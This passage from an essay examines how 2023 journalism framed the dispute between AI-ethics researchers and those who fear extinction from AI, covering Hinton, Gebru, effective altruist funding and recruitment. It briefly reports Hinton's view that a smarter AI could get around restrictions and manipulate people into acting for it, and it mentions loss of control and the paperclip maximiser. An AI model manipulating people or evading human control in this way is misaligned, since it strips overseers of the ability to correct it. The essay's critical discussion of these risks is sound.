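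Hinton also faced criticism that did not depend on the CNN interview. On 3 May the Associated Press published an article by O'Brien (2023), which Fortune ran as *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*. Margaret Mitchell told O'Brien that she was upset that Hinton had not spoken out during his decade at Google, especially after Gebru's removal. She said he was "skipping over" discrimination and hate speech to worry about "something farther off". But O'Brien also interviewed Bengio, who was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton and had been warning for years about biased data, automated weapons and job losses. The article therefore included both the dispute and a leading scientist who took both kinds of danger seriously.

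Thalen, O'Brien, Hosseini and the Fast Company interviewer wrote or asked about Hinton's treatment of Gebru, but none quoted a response from her.

### Hinton's reply to Rolling Stone

Gebru did speak to the magazine whose August article appeared in Rolling Stone India. She said that Hinton had been nowhere to be seen when Google fired her. The magazine put this to Hinton, who said that he had not interacted with her at Google and had decided not to comment publicly because colleagues he knew well and trusted disagreed about what had happened. His reply, which the magazine printed in parentheses, directly answered the question Tapper had asked three months earlier.

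The article then correctly reported that Tapper, on CNN, had asked about Hinton's absence. But it quoted only the last of the three sentences in Hinton's answer and attributed the concerns to Gebru alone. The writer added that the effect of racism and sexism on real people "is an existential concern", so readers saw a rebuttal before they saw Hinton's explanation of what he had meant.

When asked whether he stood by his position, Hinton said he did consider the possibility of digital intelligence far surpassing people and replacing them as "the apex intelligence" a more serious threat to humanity, "even though bias and discrimination are happening now and need to be confronted urgently".

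In his reply, Hinton ranked the two dangers by seriousness, but he did not suggest that anyone should postpone work on bias. The more serious danger is not always the more urgent one. A doctor may set a patient's broken arm first and still be more worried about a shadow on the patient's lung.

In the next sentence, which began "In other words", the writer said Hinton was more concerned about "his hypothetical than the present reality". This gets his ranking of the two concerns right but omits the urgency, which was half of what he had said. The writer also used "hypothetical" as if the word settled how likely the danger was. The writer then said that Rumman Chowdhury, who later led an ethics team at Twitter, "took Gebru's concerns seriously", with a "however" that implied Hinton had not.

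It was reasonable to doubt Hinton, because calling discrimination urgent in 2023 did him no harm, whereas speaking up for Gebru in 2020 might have. The writer could have made that argument openly and let readers judge it. Even so, Rolling Stone treated Hinton better than Fast Company did, because it reached him and printed his full reply, so readers could check the paraphrase against it. It did not print any comment from Gebru on the CNN remark, although she was one of the article's main subjects.

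### The order of speakers in the Washington Post

The Washington Post's article of 20 May was less personal, but the order of its speakers affected who seemed to be leading the debate and who seemed to be reacting to it. In *The debate over whether AI will destroy us is dividing Silicon Valley*, De Vynck first quoted or paraphrased each person in the following order.

| Order | Speaker | Source of the words | Main point |
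|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Testimony to Congress | AI could do significant harm and needs regulation |
| 2 | Geoffrey Hinton | Direct quotation | AI smarter than people could be 5 to 20 years away |
| 3 | Unnamed technology workers | Anonymous conversations | A takeover is not a concern for now |
| 4 | Sara Hooker, Cohere for AI | Direct quotation | Far more active researchers focus on current risks |
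| 5 | Sundar Pichai, Google | Television interview in April | Views of what AI can do differ, so humility is in order |
| 6 | Anthony Aguirre, Future of Life Institute | Direct quotation | Loss of control deserves worry, as do present problems |
| 7 | Elon Musk | Television interview that week | Google's co-founder was "cavalier" about the danger |
| 8 | Adam D'Angelo, Quora | Direct quotation | People had various motives for suggesting a pause |
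| 9 | The Stochastic Parrots authors | Written statement of 31 March | Visions of utopia or apocalypse distract from exploitation |
| 10 | Blake Lemoine, formerly of Google | Earlier interview with the Post | Google's chatbot was sentient |
| 11 | Microsoft researchers | Research paper | GPT-4 shows "sparks" of general intelligence |

The four authors first appear about three-fifths of the way through the story. De Vynck summarised their paper and reported Gebru's account of how Google had suppressed it and fired her, but he quoted them only from a seven-week-old statement. They had written it before Hinton left Google and Altman testified to Congress, so they could not have been responding to anything either man said in May. De Vynck also included the statement's attack on Musk's pause letter but left out its agreement with several of the letter's recommendations, so people who had studied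 language models' faults before ChatGPT existed entered the story as critics of the letter.

The article raised their concerns early, however. De Vynck wrote near the top that many researchers thought talk of killer AI distracted from existing problems, and soon followed with a paragraph on racist and sexist training data, false information and the neglect of most of the world's languages. Hooker's argument for concentrating on current risks appeared before Aguirre's comments on future ones. A reader who stopped halfway would have learned what the ethics side worried about, but not the names of its best-known researchers.

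De Vynck's interviews also contained the beginnings of an argument about evidence. Hooker said most risk builds gradually from the limitations that systems already have. Aguirre expected the constraints needed to keep AI under control to grow more complicated as it learned to reason better than people. Hinton had changed his mind after asking the latest models questions that he thought they could answer only if they understood them. All three points bear on whether people would have time to notice a dangerous system and correct it. But De Vynck placed Hooker's point well below Aguirre's and didn't report asking either to respond to the other.

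### Bloomberg's "Twitter beef"

In March 2023, before the CNN interview, Bloomberg sent readers a newsletter it billed as a "Twitter beef, explained". The newsletter promoted a magazine feature about effective altruism and fear of AI, and described a "bitter feud" now "playing out online between two people", Yudkowsky and Altman. A blog reposted it as *Open AI Dangerous Technology*.

There was little evidence of a fight between Altman and Yudkowsky. In his tweet about a Nobel Peace Prize for Yudkowsky, Altman also credited him with doing more than anyone to speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence. That could be a cruel joke on someone trying to prevent an AI catastrophe. Bloomberg's writer said the tweet was trolling if "read a certain way." Yudkowsky said he couldn't know, and Altman declined to comment.

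The rest of the quarrel came from separate statements that look like a conversation in the order the newsletter presented them. The newsletter quoted Altman's general remark that the benefits of AI "can be so amazing" that the challenges were worth facing. NewsBusters, a conservative site that criticises the media, traces the remark to a tweet of 26 December 2022. The newsletter set it against Yudkowsky's account, on a podcast in February 2023, of crying alone at night after OpenAI was founded in 2015. Bloomberg's writer then presented the Nobel tweet, an ambiguous joke, as a further hurt to Yudkowsky.

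The writer seems to have known that this was flimsy, calling the affair a "catfight" and ending the newsletter with a selfie of Altman with Yudkowsky and the singer Grimes. The writer concluded that everyone could still meet at parties, whatever happened. NewsBusters complained that Bloomberg was trivialising the dangers of AI and promoting Altman's optimism. The complaint about trivialising is fair, at least about the ending. The complaint about promoting Altman's optimism is weaker, since the writer invited readers to suspect him of mocking a man in despair.

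The ethics side does not appear. The newsletter opened with the question of whether increasingly powerful AI was good or bad news, and gave extinction and utopia as the answers. Both answers depend on the technology becoming enormously powerful. A researcher who doubts that it will, or who studies how today's software affects loan applicants, has no obvious side to take between Yudkowsky and Altman.

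### Did journalists make it personal?

One criticism of this coverage is that it turned a dispute about evidence into one about personalities, sometimes through a single word. In Berlin in June, Whittaker said there was no evidence that AI was close to becoming a malevolent superintelligence. Meyer wrote that she "scoffed", a verb that presented her claim about the evidence as an attitude rather than as something others could challenge.

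Fast Company's interviewer did ask Whittaker about the substance of Hinton's argument, but misdescribed it by asking whether people should worry that AI would "come to life" and wipe out humanity. She replied that large models showed no evidence of having "the spark of consciousness" and that people could still unplug the servers. Hinton's argument did not require consciousness. He had told CNN that a smarter system would get around restrictions and manipulate people, and O'Brien reported that he told a conference the next day that machines which couldn't pull levers themselves could get people to pull them. If he was right, unplugging the servers might not be easy. The interviewer could have asked Whittaker about this, and readers would have learned more from her answer than from her opinion of Hinton's career.

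Journalists can reply that the participants needed little encouragement. Whittaker's remarks about Hinton's money and his "redemption tour" were her own, and Mitchell chose to call his concerns a privilege. Axios quoted a tweet in which Bender described the pause letter as "dripping with #AIHype". Researchers also attacked each other's motives when no reporter was interviewing them. Later in 2023, VentureBeat reported on public posts in which Hinton and Bengio argued with Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher. The sceptics suggested, among other objections, that large technology companies were using fears of extinction to consolidate their power.

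This reply is largely right about the source of the hostility but less convincing about the reporting, because reporters choose what to ask and how to summarise an earlier answer. News of Hinton's departure could also produce agreement. The Daily Mail asked Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had often clashed with Hinton, to comment on it. Marcus writes in *AI risks, short-term and long* that he tried to set their differences aside, then sent his comments to Hinton. The two still disagreed about technical matters but found that they shared a view of AI's short-term and long-term risks.

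Hinton's conduct was also relevant to the disagreement. Whittaker told Fast Company that raising concerns works only if the people who raise them are safe, and that colleagues who stay silent endorse an environment that punishes people for speaking up. If she was right, the public can't count on AI companies to reveal what their researchers find, including any sign of the loss of control that Hinton feared. Yet Hinton had told Tapper that technology companies were the most likely to see how to keep AI under control.

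The two sides had a real disagreement about whether companies with so much at stake can be trusted to deal with the dangers of their own products. Tapper came close to it when, shortly after asking about Gebru, he asked Hinton whether the companies were too invested in AI, in money and in power, to be part of the solution. But he did not ask whether Gebru's exit was a reason to distrust Google. West Hawaii Today published Hosseini's doubts about Hinton's faith in the companies, but Hinton did not have to answer them because they appeared in an op-ed. Rolling Stone India carried Hinton's replies about his silence and about which danger was worse, but nothing from him on whether Gebru's case had affected his trust in Google.

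## Profiles of women and minority researchers as early warners

Those replies appeared in an article Lorena O'Neil wrote for Rolling Stone in August 2023, which Rolling Stone India reprinted as "These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI". Hinton was a minor figure in the article, which profiled five researchers who had studied harmful software for years: Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini, Safiya Noble, Rumman Chowdhury and Seeta Peña Gangadharan. O'Neil told how each woman came to her subject, described the harm that followed, and ended with the plea "This time, let's listen." New York magazine, the Guardian and TIME published similar profiles that year.

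These profiles described who the ethics researchers were and how long they had been at work, which most guides to the camps had left out. They also implied that the women had foreseen the danger then in the news and that nobody had paid attention, but both ideas are only partly right.

### What the five women had found

As a student, Buolamwini noticed that face-detection software often missed her dark-skinned face but had no trouble with her fair-skinned roommate's. A few years later it happened again, with a mirror she had designed to lay a celebrity's face over the viewer's. When she put on a white Halloween mask, the software detected the mask. She then tried a thousand pictures and found that software had labelled Michelle Obama and Oprah Winfrey as male. In the paper she wrote with Gebru, the error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women, against 0.8% for white men.

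O'Neil went on to the case of Porcha Woodruff, whom police arrested after a false facial match and held for 11 hours while she was eight months pregnant. Her case is less closely related to Buolamwini and Gebru's research than it appears, because they measured how often software mistook a person's sex, whereas police use software to match a suspect's face to a name, a different task with its own error rate. The 34.7% figure is good evidence that companies had not made their software work for dark-skinned women, but it doesn't measure how often police arrest the wrong person.

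Chowdhury's evidence came from inside Twitter, where she led an ethics team that found the company's picture-cropping software favoured white women's faces over those of people of colour. O'Neil also credited the team with a randomised experiment on nearly two million accounts, which found that Twitter's algorithm amplified the political right more than the left. In Canada the boost was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. This finding fits awkwardly in an article about marginalised people, since few readers would consider Conservative politicians marginalised or think the boost harmed them.

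The dates are also confused. O'Neil writes that Chowdhury joined Twitter in the spring after Gebru left Google (2021), but the experiment ended in August 2020. Perhaps her team analysed data that colleagues had already collected. In TIME's *Rumman Chowdhury*, Perrigo, Bergengruen and colleagues (2023) described a finding about right-wing news sources during the 2020 US elections. A reader of both magazines would struggle to say what the research had shown.

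Noble's best-known finding dates from around 2009 or soon after, when she searched Google for "Black girls" while looking for activities for her daughter and nieces and got racist pornography. She wrote a book about such results, *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018). O'Neil gave equal space to Noble's theory that Google had scanned library books partly to collect text, which it might later have used to train its chatbot, Bard. Google told the magazine that it trains on data from the open web, while its own technical report lists books among the training data. It is unclear from either statement whether Google trained Bard on the scanned library books, and O'Neil fairly presented the idea as a hunch that had become a theory.

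Gangadharan, a professor at the London School of Economics, fears that people are losing the ability to refuse computer systems that assess them, a worry that would remain even if every dataset were fair. A member of her team interviewed an older Black woman, identified by the pseudonym Mellow, who had sought housing in Los Angeles. Caseworkers entered her details into a computer system and told her that her "vulnerability index" score made her ineligible. After several appeals failed, she cornered a city official at a public event, and the official approved a review aimed at finding her a place. Her case shows that a score can become very hard to challenge, though a single case can't show how common this is.

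In profiling Gebru, O'Neil relied on the Stochastic Parrots paper and its argument about skewed sources. For example, women and girls made up less than 15% of Wikipedia's contributors, and 67% of Reddit's users were men. O'Neil then wrote that "the results were troubling" and described a test in which GPT-2, an early language model, continued "the man worked as" with a car salesman at Wal-Mart and "the woman worked as" with a prostitute. A group of scientists in California ran this test, though readers could easily take it for Gebru's. Weil (2023), in *You Are Not a Parrot*, New York magazine's profile of Emily Bender, explained that the Stochastic Parrots paper synthesized existing criticisms and was not original research. So more people had given these warnings than the few whom magazines profiled.

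### Whether the women had warned of extinction

Early in the article, O'Neil wrote that as AI took off, "the men who created them have cried crisis". She described Hinton's appearance on the front page of the New York Times, quoted the extinction statement in full, and then asked, "How would that risk have changed if we'd listened to Gebru?"

Grammatically, "that risk" can only refer to extinction. But the next paragraphs are about biased data, lost jobs and Kenyan workers who earned as little as $1.32 an hour for reading about child abuse and murder to help train ChatGPT to avoid those subjects. O'Neil then wrote that AI's problems "aren't hypothetical", so she had changed the subject without answering her own question.

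The women may have seen an early stage of the same danger. People could lose control suddenly, to a superintelligent machine, or gradually, as institutions hand decisions to software that few employees understand and fewer are willing to overrule. Mellow's case was a small example of the gradual loss, since her appeals failed until she confronted an official in person. Buolamwini blamed "an overreliance on technical systems". If governments had insisted years ago that a named person answer for every such decision, institutions might now find it harder to hand bigger decisions to more powerful systems.

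Presenting Buolamwini and Gebru as early warners about human extinction from AI misstates their views. Buolamwini said that lives were at stake "but not because of some super intelligent system". The Guardian's *'There was all sorts of toxic behaviour'* (2023) quotes a Facebook post Gebru wrote years before ChatGPT, in which she said, "I'm not worried about machines taking over the world". She was worried about groupthink and arrogance among AI researchers. Yudkowsky did predict extinction, long before Hinton.

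A simpler view is that these are different dangers. A company could remove the bias from its hiring software, pay its data workers properly and document all its training text, and still build a system it couldn't control. Police could also keep arresting the wrong people even if superintelligence were impossible. If the dangers are separate, the answer to O'Neil's question is "hardly at all". Her five subjects didn't need to predict extinction to be right about face recognition, but her contrast between them and the men is weaker. Hinton could have spoken up for Gebru sooner, but his 2023 warning was about a different danger from hers.

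The two dangers could still have a common cause. O'Neil wrote that Gebru saw an "arms race gearing up" to launch bigger language models. Gebru told the Guardian that companies would not regulate themselves without outside pressure, and that Google didn't want "someone like me who's going to get in your way". TIME's *Timnit Gebru* (2023) summarizes the Stochastic Parrots paper as arguing that biased models resulted from choosing "speed over safety". The pause letter, which warned of something much worse than bias, also criticized a race between laboratories.

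This is the best answer to O'Neil's question, but it depends on who would have listened. If Google alone had listened, OpenAI could still have released ChatGPT. Christopher Manning, a Stanford computational linguist, gave Weil the reason companies usually offer for continuing, that someone with fewer scruples will otherwise do it. The warnings would have had to lead to laws that bound every company, and Gebru did want regulation. Requiring outside tests before release and protecting employees who object would have made dangerous results harder to hide. These measures might also have given researchers more time to work out how to control a system smarter than people, though they would not have solved that problem themselves.

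The paper discusses speed less than TIME suggests. Its subtitle is "Can Language Models Be Too Big?", and Weil lists its main complaints as encoded bias, training data too vast to examine, harm to the climate, and technology that freezes language as it was in the past. Only the complaint about training data is close to the extinction-risk side's fear that companies were building things they did not understand.

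Gebru would probably dislike being included in this common cause. She told the Guardian that talk of a takeover "ascribes agency to a tool rather than the humans building the tool", which lets the builders avoid blame. That suspicion is fair when the person warning of a takeover runs an AI company. But a company can be to blame for a system that does things nobody there intended, just as an engineer who builds a weak dam is responsible for the flood even though nobody directed the water.

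### Chowdhury's explanation of the doomers

Chowdhury told O'Neil that the race, gender and income of the doomers were "unsurprising". In her view, people who are rich, white or male enough to escape structural inequality don't see it as one of the world's biggest problems, and so they worry about whether AI could set off a nuclear weapon.

This plausibly explains what people notice, as Buolamwini's experience with the mirror suggests. Money may have a similar effect. A rich person can hire a good lawyer after a false arrest but can't buy a way out of human extinction, so extinction may loom larger among their remaining fears, whether or not it is likely.

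To explain who believes what, the theory needs a comparison that O'Neil did not provide. If 80% of senior people in AI were men, and 80% of those who feared extinction were also men, the second group would be mostly male, but being a man would have no connection with the fear. Chowdhury would need to show that the people who fear extinction are whiter, richer or more male than colleagues in the same field who do not. Andreessen and LeCun are an obvious difficulty for the theory, because they are prominent men in technology who think the fear is nonsense.

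Even a correct account of where a belief came from does not settle whether it is true. Buolamwini's skin colour helps to explain why she tested the software, but the error rate doesn't depend on who measures it. Chowdhury's argument has more force against claims about extinction, which nobody can measure directly. The public has to rely partly on expert judgement about that risk, and if the experts share a blind spot, their agreement is weaker evidence. That is a good reason to give less weight to a list of signatures and more to the arguments, which Chowdhury's theory does not rebut.

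TIME reported a related argument by Gebru and Torres, who use the acronym TESCREAL for a cluster of beliefs held by some of the people trying to build artificial general intelligence. They argue that these beliefs have links to eugenics, though such links wouldn't show that the beliefs are false. They also argue that the beliefs lead followers to tolerate severe inequality and poverty if this makes a good outcome from AI slightly more likely. A reporter could have checked this claim about behaviour against what those followers fund and recommend.

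Chowdhury also had a complaint that was more about power than demography. As she heard it, the builders of AI were saying that they would make something horrible enough to kill everyone, and that only they had the skill to deal with it. O'Neil supported this with TIME's report that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI law. The report is good evidence about OpenAI, but O'Neil wrote that "the Doomers" were quietly resisting regulation, which also accuses Hinton, who had left his company, and the academics who signed the statement.

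### A linguist, an octopus and a bear

Weil's profile of Bender came out on 1 March 2023, four weeks before the pause letter. It begins with "Nobody likes an I-told-you-so" and lists recent embarrassments, such as the "creepy love letters" from Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Weil wrote that Bender "co-wrote the octopus paper" before all of these. Bender published that paper in 2020 with the linguist Alexander Koller.

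The paper describes two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is brilliant at spotting patterns, and it eventually learns to predict one islander's replies well enough to impersonate him. Then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking her and asks what she can do with some sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, so it can't help her. Bender and Koller argue that words get their meaning from things in the world, so a program that has seen only words can't learn what they mean.

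Weil gave Manning more space to disagree with Bender than O'Neil or the Guardian gave any technical opponent. Manning argued that knowing what a word means comes down to knowing where people use it, so a program that has read billions of words may have learned a good deal of meaning. He also admitted that he found meaning hard to define and that his case was not "a very formal argument". Weil noted that Manning was a partner in a fund that invested in AI companies, while Bender had no financial stake.

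In its September 2023 entry on Bender, TIME called the octopus paper "prescient". Bender's warning that readers would imagine a mind behind fluent text was borne out in 2022, when a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, announced that the company's chatbot was sentient. The paper's prediction that a program trained only on text couldn't help an islander fend off a bear held up less well, since ordinary chatbots could give sensible advice on this by 2023. Bender could answer that their training text is full of advice about bears, but in that case the islander's request for help no longer tests whether a program understands.

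Stories about people who were right too soon generally have a weakness, which is that readers who learn that a researcher was right about one thing tend to trust the rest. In Rolling Stone, O'Neil reported measured error rates, then Chowdhury's description of language models as "spicy autocorrect", and finally a flat statement that these models "won't become sentient". The error rates are evidence about face software in the late 2010s, not about what language models can do or may become.

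### Biography in the Guardian, and TIME's hundred names

The Guardian published John Harris's interview with Gebru on 22 May and filed it under "Life and style". Harris described her flight from war as a teenager, a Massachusetts teacher who resented immigrants in the hardest classes, and an assault on her and a friend in a San Francisco bar, after which police handcuffed the friend. He also reported that men had harassed her at a Google party during a conference in Montreal. These experiences help explain why she distrusts an industry that thinks of itself as progressive.

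The profiles left little space for Gebru's research, though Harris described an early project in which she used patterns of car ownership to reveal how neighbourhoods differed in ethnicity, income, crime and voting. He suggested that such methods could become surveillance, and Gebru admitted that "none of those bells went off in my head" at the time. This is one of the few moments in these profiles when the person giving the warning acknowledges that she once missed something herself, and it makes her more believable.

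Stories told through one person's life can also be imprecise. Harris wrote that Gebru counted the Black people at a conference with 8,500 delegates and found "only six people of colour", which can't be right in a field with so many researchers from Asia. In Rolling Stone India, Gebru spoke only of Black attendees. Weil wrote that Gebru and Margaret Mitchell lost their jobs after the Stochastic Parrots paper came out, but gave dates before its publication. Weil and TIME both said that Gebru refused to take her name off the paper. O'Neil and Harris gave the less heroic but more accurate account that she had conditionally offered to remove it.

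TIME's list of the 100 most influential people in AI, published on 7 September, was the least divisive of these projects. In *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI*, Jacobs (2023) called it "a map of the relationships and power centers" behind the technology. The full list in the Daily Tribune has four categories, none of which separates the two sides. Gebru, Bender, Hinton and Bengio are all "Thinkers", and Buolamwini is a "Shaper", as are Yudkowsky and Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. In its press release, TIME (2023) counted 41 women and nonbinary people and grouped researchers on "AI ethics, bias and safety" together.

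The quarrel reappeared in the individual entries. TIME described Bender as "a crucial foil" to a "growing chorus of alarmists", although several of those alarmists were on the same list. The list also included Chowdhury, but not Noble or Gangadharan. TIME announced a dinner on "Women in AI" with Meta as its presenting partner, an odd choice given that these researchers study the power of large technology companies.

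TIME covered the workers who clean up AI's training data better than the other magazines did. Weil and O'Neil both mentioned the low pay of Kenyan content moderators but named none of them. TIME included Richard Mathenge. People of Color in Tech (2023) reported that he was one of 150 moderators who voted in May to form a union. In July, he and three former ChatGPT colleagues asked lawmakers to investigate the outsourcing of such work in Kenya. Readers could see him as acting on a problem as well as suffering from it.

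### Were they ignored?

Crediting these women corrected an imbalance. Brookings' *Recognizing the unhidden figures in AI* criticizes a New York Times guide to the people behind modern AI for leaving out women entirely. The profiles also described the history of present harms and identified victims, such as Woodruff and Mellow, which made it harder to dismiss bias as a minor technical fault.

Plenty of people had heard these researchers' warnings, although "tried to warn us" suggests that nobody had. Buolamwini gave a TED talk on biased algorithms in 2016, and TIME later reported that it had more than 1.7 million views. Reporters wrote about the Stochastic Parrots paper within days of Gebru's exit, according to Bender's list of coverage on the University of Washington's *Stochastic Parrots* page. Fortune's *Timnit Gebru* (2021) honoured her for having "tirelessly sounded the alarm". O'Neil's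 own article reports that Buolamwini had just spoken to President Biden at a private meeting, and that Chowdhury was running a public test of chatbots with White House support. Chowdhury later became the US State Department's envoy for AI, according to UC San Diego.

Some of the warnings had practical effects. According to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Dr Joy Buolamwini*, Buolamwini's research with Gebru "compelled" three technology giants to halt sales of face recognition to police. That is probably too strong, because the companies acted in June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, but the study had given them something specific to answer for. In Fortune's *Ex-Google AI skeptic Timnit Gebru starts anew* (2022), Gebru said that a number of cities had banned police use of the technology but that its harms were still growing, and pointed to automated surveillance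 at the US-Mexico border.

Governments and companies had often heard the women and then acted as they pleased. A magazine profile may help when nobody has heard a warning, but more publicity may achieve little when a company has heard it and forced out its author. People who agree with her then need laws, unions or some other source of pressure. Gebru drew this lesson in the Guardian. O'Neil did describe the organisations her subjects had founded, but only near the end of an article that mostly presented them as people others failed to listen to.

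The researchers themselves helped create this story. In March 2023 the researchers who wrote the Stochastic Parrots paper held an event to look back at it, and DAIR's *Stochastic Parrots Day* (2023) states that many of the harms the paper warned about had "unfortunately occurred". Gebru is writing a book that Family Action Network's *Timnit Gebru, Ph.D* describes as part memoir. Researchers who want the public to care about bias have good reason to talk about their lives, because a personal story, such as one about holding a white mask up to a camera, is easier to remember than an error rate.

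Profiles suit some researchers far better than others. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had criticised the pause letter and study exaggerated claims about AI, but neither had a dramatic exit from Google to recount. TIME put them on its list (Princeton University, *TIME magazine's TIME100 artificial intelligence list honors six Princetonians*, 2023), but Rolling Stone's account of who had warned the public leaves them out. Anyone can check a claim that a program is biased by testing the program, but a reader who knew the ethics side only through these profiles could think its case rested on what had happened to a few women.

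## Portraits of the people who feared extinction

Magazine profiles of the ethics side mostly described each woman and her findings. Feature writers covering the extinction-risk side focused more on the group, including who funded it, how its members lived and where it found recruits. Detailed examples appeared in Bloomberg Businessweek in March 2023, the Washington Post in July and Politico in the last three months of the year.

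All three outlets combined facts about money with claims about motive and about whether AI could destroy humanity. Each of these needs different evidence. A foundation's records can confirm a $5 million grant, but they can't show whether the donor hoped to save the world or protect an investment. Neither motive would change what a future AI system could do.

### The Bay Area scene

On 7 March Businessweek published Ellen Huet's feature on effective altruists and rationalists, two overlapping communities around San Francisco. Rationalists try to reason more clearly than most people, and many learned from Yudkowsky to worry about AI. Huet reported that Open Philanthropy's grants to protect the long-term future had risen from $2 million in 2015 to more than $100 million in 2021. The foundation gave Yudkowsky's institute $7.7 million in 2019. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency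 exchange FTX, had also backed a fund that gave $100 million a year to such causes, until his fortune collapsed in 2022.

The most serious part of the feature concerned sexual harassment and abuse, which eight women told Huet were common in the community. Five women accused men in it of sexual assault or misconduct. One said that she lost job offers and speaking invitations after she confronted a prominent AI researcher, and that people told her such allegations harmed the cause of AI safety. In 2018 two people accused a volunteer at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) of abusing them. A committee there had largely cleared him of earlier claims, describing him as "aligned with CFAR's goals". After an outcry the centre apologised, disbanded the committee and banned him from its events.

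Huet argued that the fear of extinction made this behaviour easier to excuse. Qiaochu Yuan, a former rationalist, told her that people will do "all sorts of crazy stuff" if they think it will help prevent the end of the world. The committee's words give her argument some support, because the committee counted a man's usefulness to the cause in his favour. But churches and film studios have also protected valuable men, so a sense of mission may matter more than what the mission is.

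Members replied on their online forums that Huet should have made it clearer that several cases were years old and that the community had already banned some of the men. Others, including a woman who said she had experienced abuse there, accused them of minimising the problem. Eight interviews can show that women suffered and that leaders handled complaints badly, but not whether abuse was more common there than elsewhere.

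One forum member suggested that women might face more harassment in the community because men outnumbered them. Suppose one man in every hundred harasses women. A community of 900 men and 100 women would have nine harassers, while a community of 500 men and 500 women would have five. Each woman in the first community would be at much greater risk, even though its men behaved no worse on average. If that is part of the explanation, the belief about AI matters less than Huet suggested, but the community has just as much reason to act on complaints.

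Huet ended with the paper clip maximiser, a thought experiment about an AI that pursues the goal of making paper clips until it has destroyed everything else. She wrote that the subculture was "mimicking that tunnel vision" in its pursuit of saving the world. The comparison is clever, but it turns an argument about AI into a criticism of the people who make that argument, and a reader could easily conclude that their fear was itself a product of tunnel vision.

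Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, a former chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, gave Huet a better reason for doubt. She said that when high-status members called AI risk vital, others deferred to them, because agreeing put you in "the cool kids group". If so, the shared fears of a thousand effective altruists may be much weaker evidence than a thousand independent opinions. This applies much less to Hinton, who spent his career outside the movement and changed his mind late.

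### Recruitment at Stanford

The Washington Post published Nitasha Tiku's article on university clubs in early July. *Washington Post article about EA university groups* (Lizka, 2023), a thread on an effective altruist forum, gives the headline as "How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse". The subtitle described a "billionaire-backed movement" that was recruiting students to fight "killer AI".

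Tiku's reporting on the money was solid. In the full text, which the Anchorage Daily News reprinted, she reported that Open Philanthropy had given two Stanford professors more than $1.5 million to start a research initiative on existential risk. A new fellowship could pay student organisers up to $80,000 a year, plus up to $100,000 for their groups' expenses. Clubs had appeared on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe.

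Tiku's main student subject was Gabriel Mukobi, who had founded Stanford's AI alignment group. He had published a plan, with a diagram of a tree, to "funnel" the most promising students towards the field and avoid approaching "unaligned AI professors". He also offered free bubble tea to anyone who came to an introductory talk. Tiku described him as patient and self-deprecating in person, and he told her he understood why some people found the movement cultish.

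Tiku's wording elsewhere was less generous than in her account of Mukobi. She described donors as recruiting "an army" and said they had "funneled" money into a pipeline. She also wrote, in her own voice, that some students were focused on "a purely hypothetical risk". "Hypothetical" is accurate, since nobody has seen an AI wipe out humanity, but it applies equally to nuclear winter, which Tiku listed among the "familiar threats" in the same Stanford course. Any difference between the two risks would have to lie in the evidence, such as climate models for nuclear winter and the behaviour of AI systems for AI risk. By adding "purely", Tiku dismissed the evidence about AI without examining it.

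The article did contain one argument about whether the danger was real. Paul Edwards, who taught the course with the epidemiologist Steve Luby, said that AI would not take over the computers it needed to end humanity, because there would be "too many humans in the loop" for the next 20 or 30 years. Luby found the case for concern more persuasive. The article briefly quoted Gebru, who said that people worried about extinction had "hijacked" the conversation. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, answered that algorithmic racism deserved a strong response too, and that both problems came from AI systems not behaving as their programmers intended.

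Tiku raised a question about the motives of Holden Karnofsky, then a co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, whose wife and brother-in-law had co-founded Anthropic. These family ties are relevant to judging his later advice on AI, but they can't explain why Open Philanthropy made AI a priority in 2016, about five years before Anthropic existed.

On 6 July Aaron Gertler of Open Philanthropy replied in Lizka's thread. He thanked Tiku for letting the foundation respond to several points before publication and gave context for her largest figures. She had written, directly after a sentence about recruiting students, that Open Philanthropy had spent "nearly half a billion dollars" on a pipeline of talent. Gertler confirmed that the foundation had spent that much on AI in total over eight years, but said less than 5% of it had gone to student activities. A student might receive $80,000 only for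 taking a year off to organise full-time in an expensive city. He said a typical group spent about $2,800 on food, $1,500 on books, $200 on digital services and $3,000 on an annual retreat, or $7,500 in all.

His correction makes the clubs look much more ordinary. Still, 5% of half a billion dollars is $25 million, and few student causes have a sponsor that could spend close to that much. Tiku was right to report the money, but she needed to tell readers how little of the headline sum reached students.

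### Advisers in Washington

The strongest reporting on money was Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), published in October. It covered the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places technology experts in government offices and think tanks for a year or two. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. The three senators leading work on AI legislation under Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity, and another senator's fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

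Open Philanthropy had also granted $97 million to a technology think tank at Georgetown University and, in 2023 alone, more than $15 million to RAND, a large policy institute. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who provides most of the foundation's money, had invested in Anthropic, and the foundation had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Bordelon therefore had good reason to ask whether the people paying for advice on AI law also stood to gain from it.

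Deborah Raji, a researcher at Berkeley, thought OpenAI and Anthropic might gain from licensing, because only a few companies could afford to comply if the government required a licence to build advanced AI. Levine replied that such rules would burden the largest companies most, since start-ups building less dangerous systems would be exempt. He was probably right about small firms that stay small, but Raji's argument was about firms that wanted to compete with OpenAI, and they would need the licence before they had OpenAI's money.

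Other facts in the article fit less well with a scheme for profit. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had publicly opposed licensing in June because it looked like "picking winners". Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the institute did not select fellows for their views on long-term risk. Bordelon found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy welcomed candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophes, although it also welcomed people with other views.

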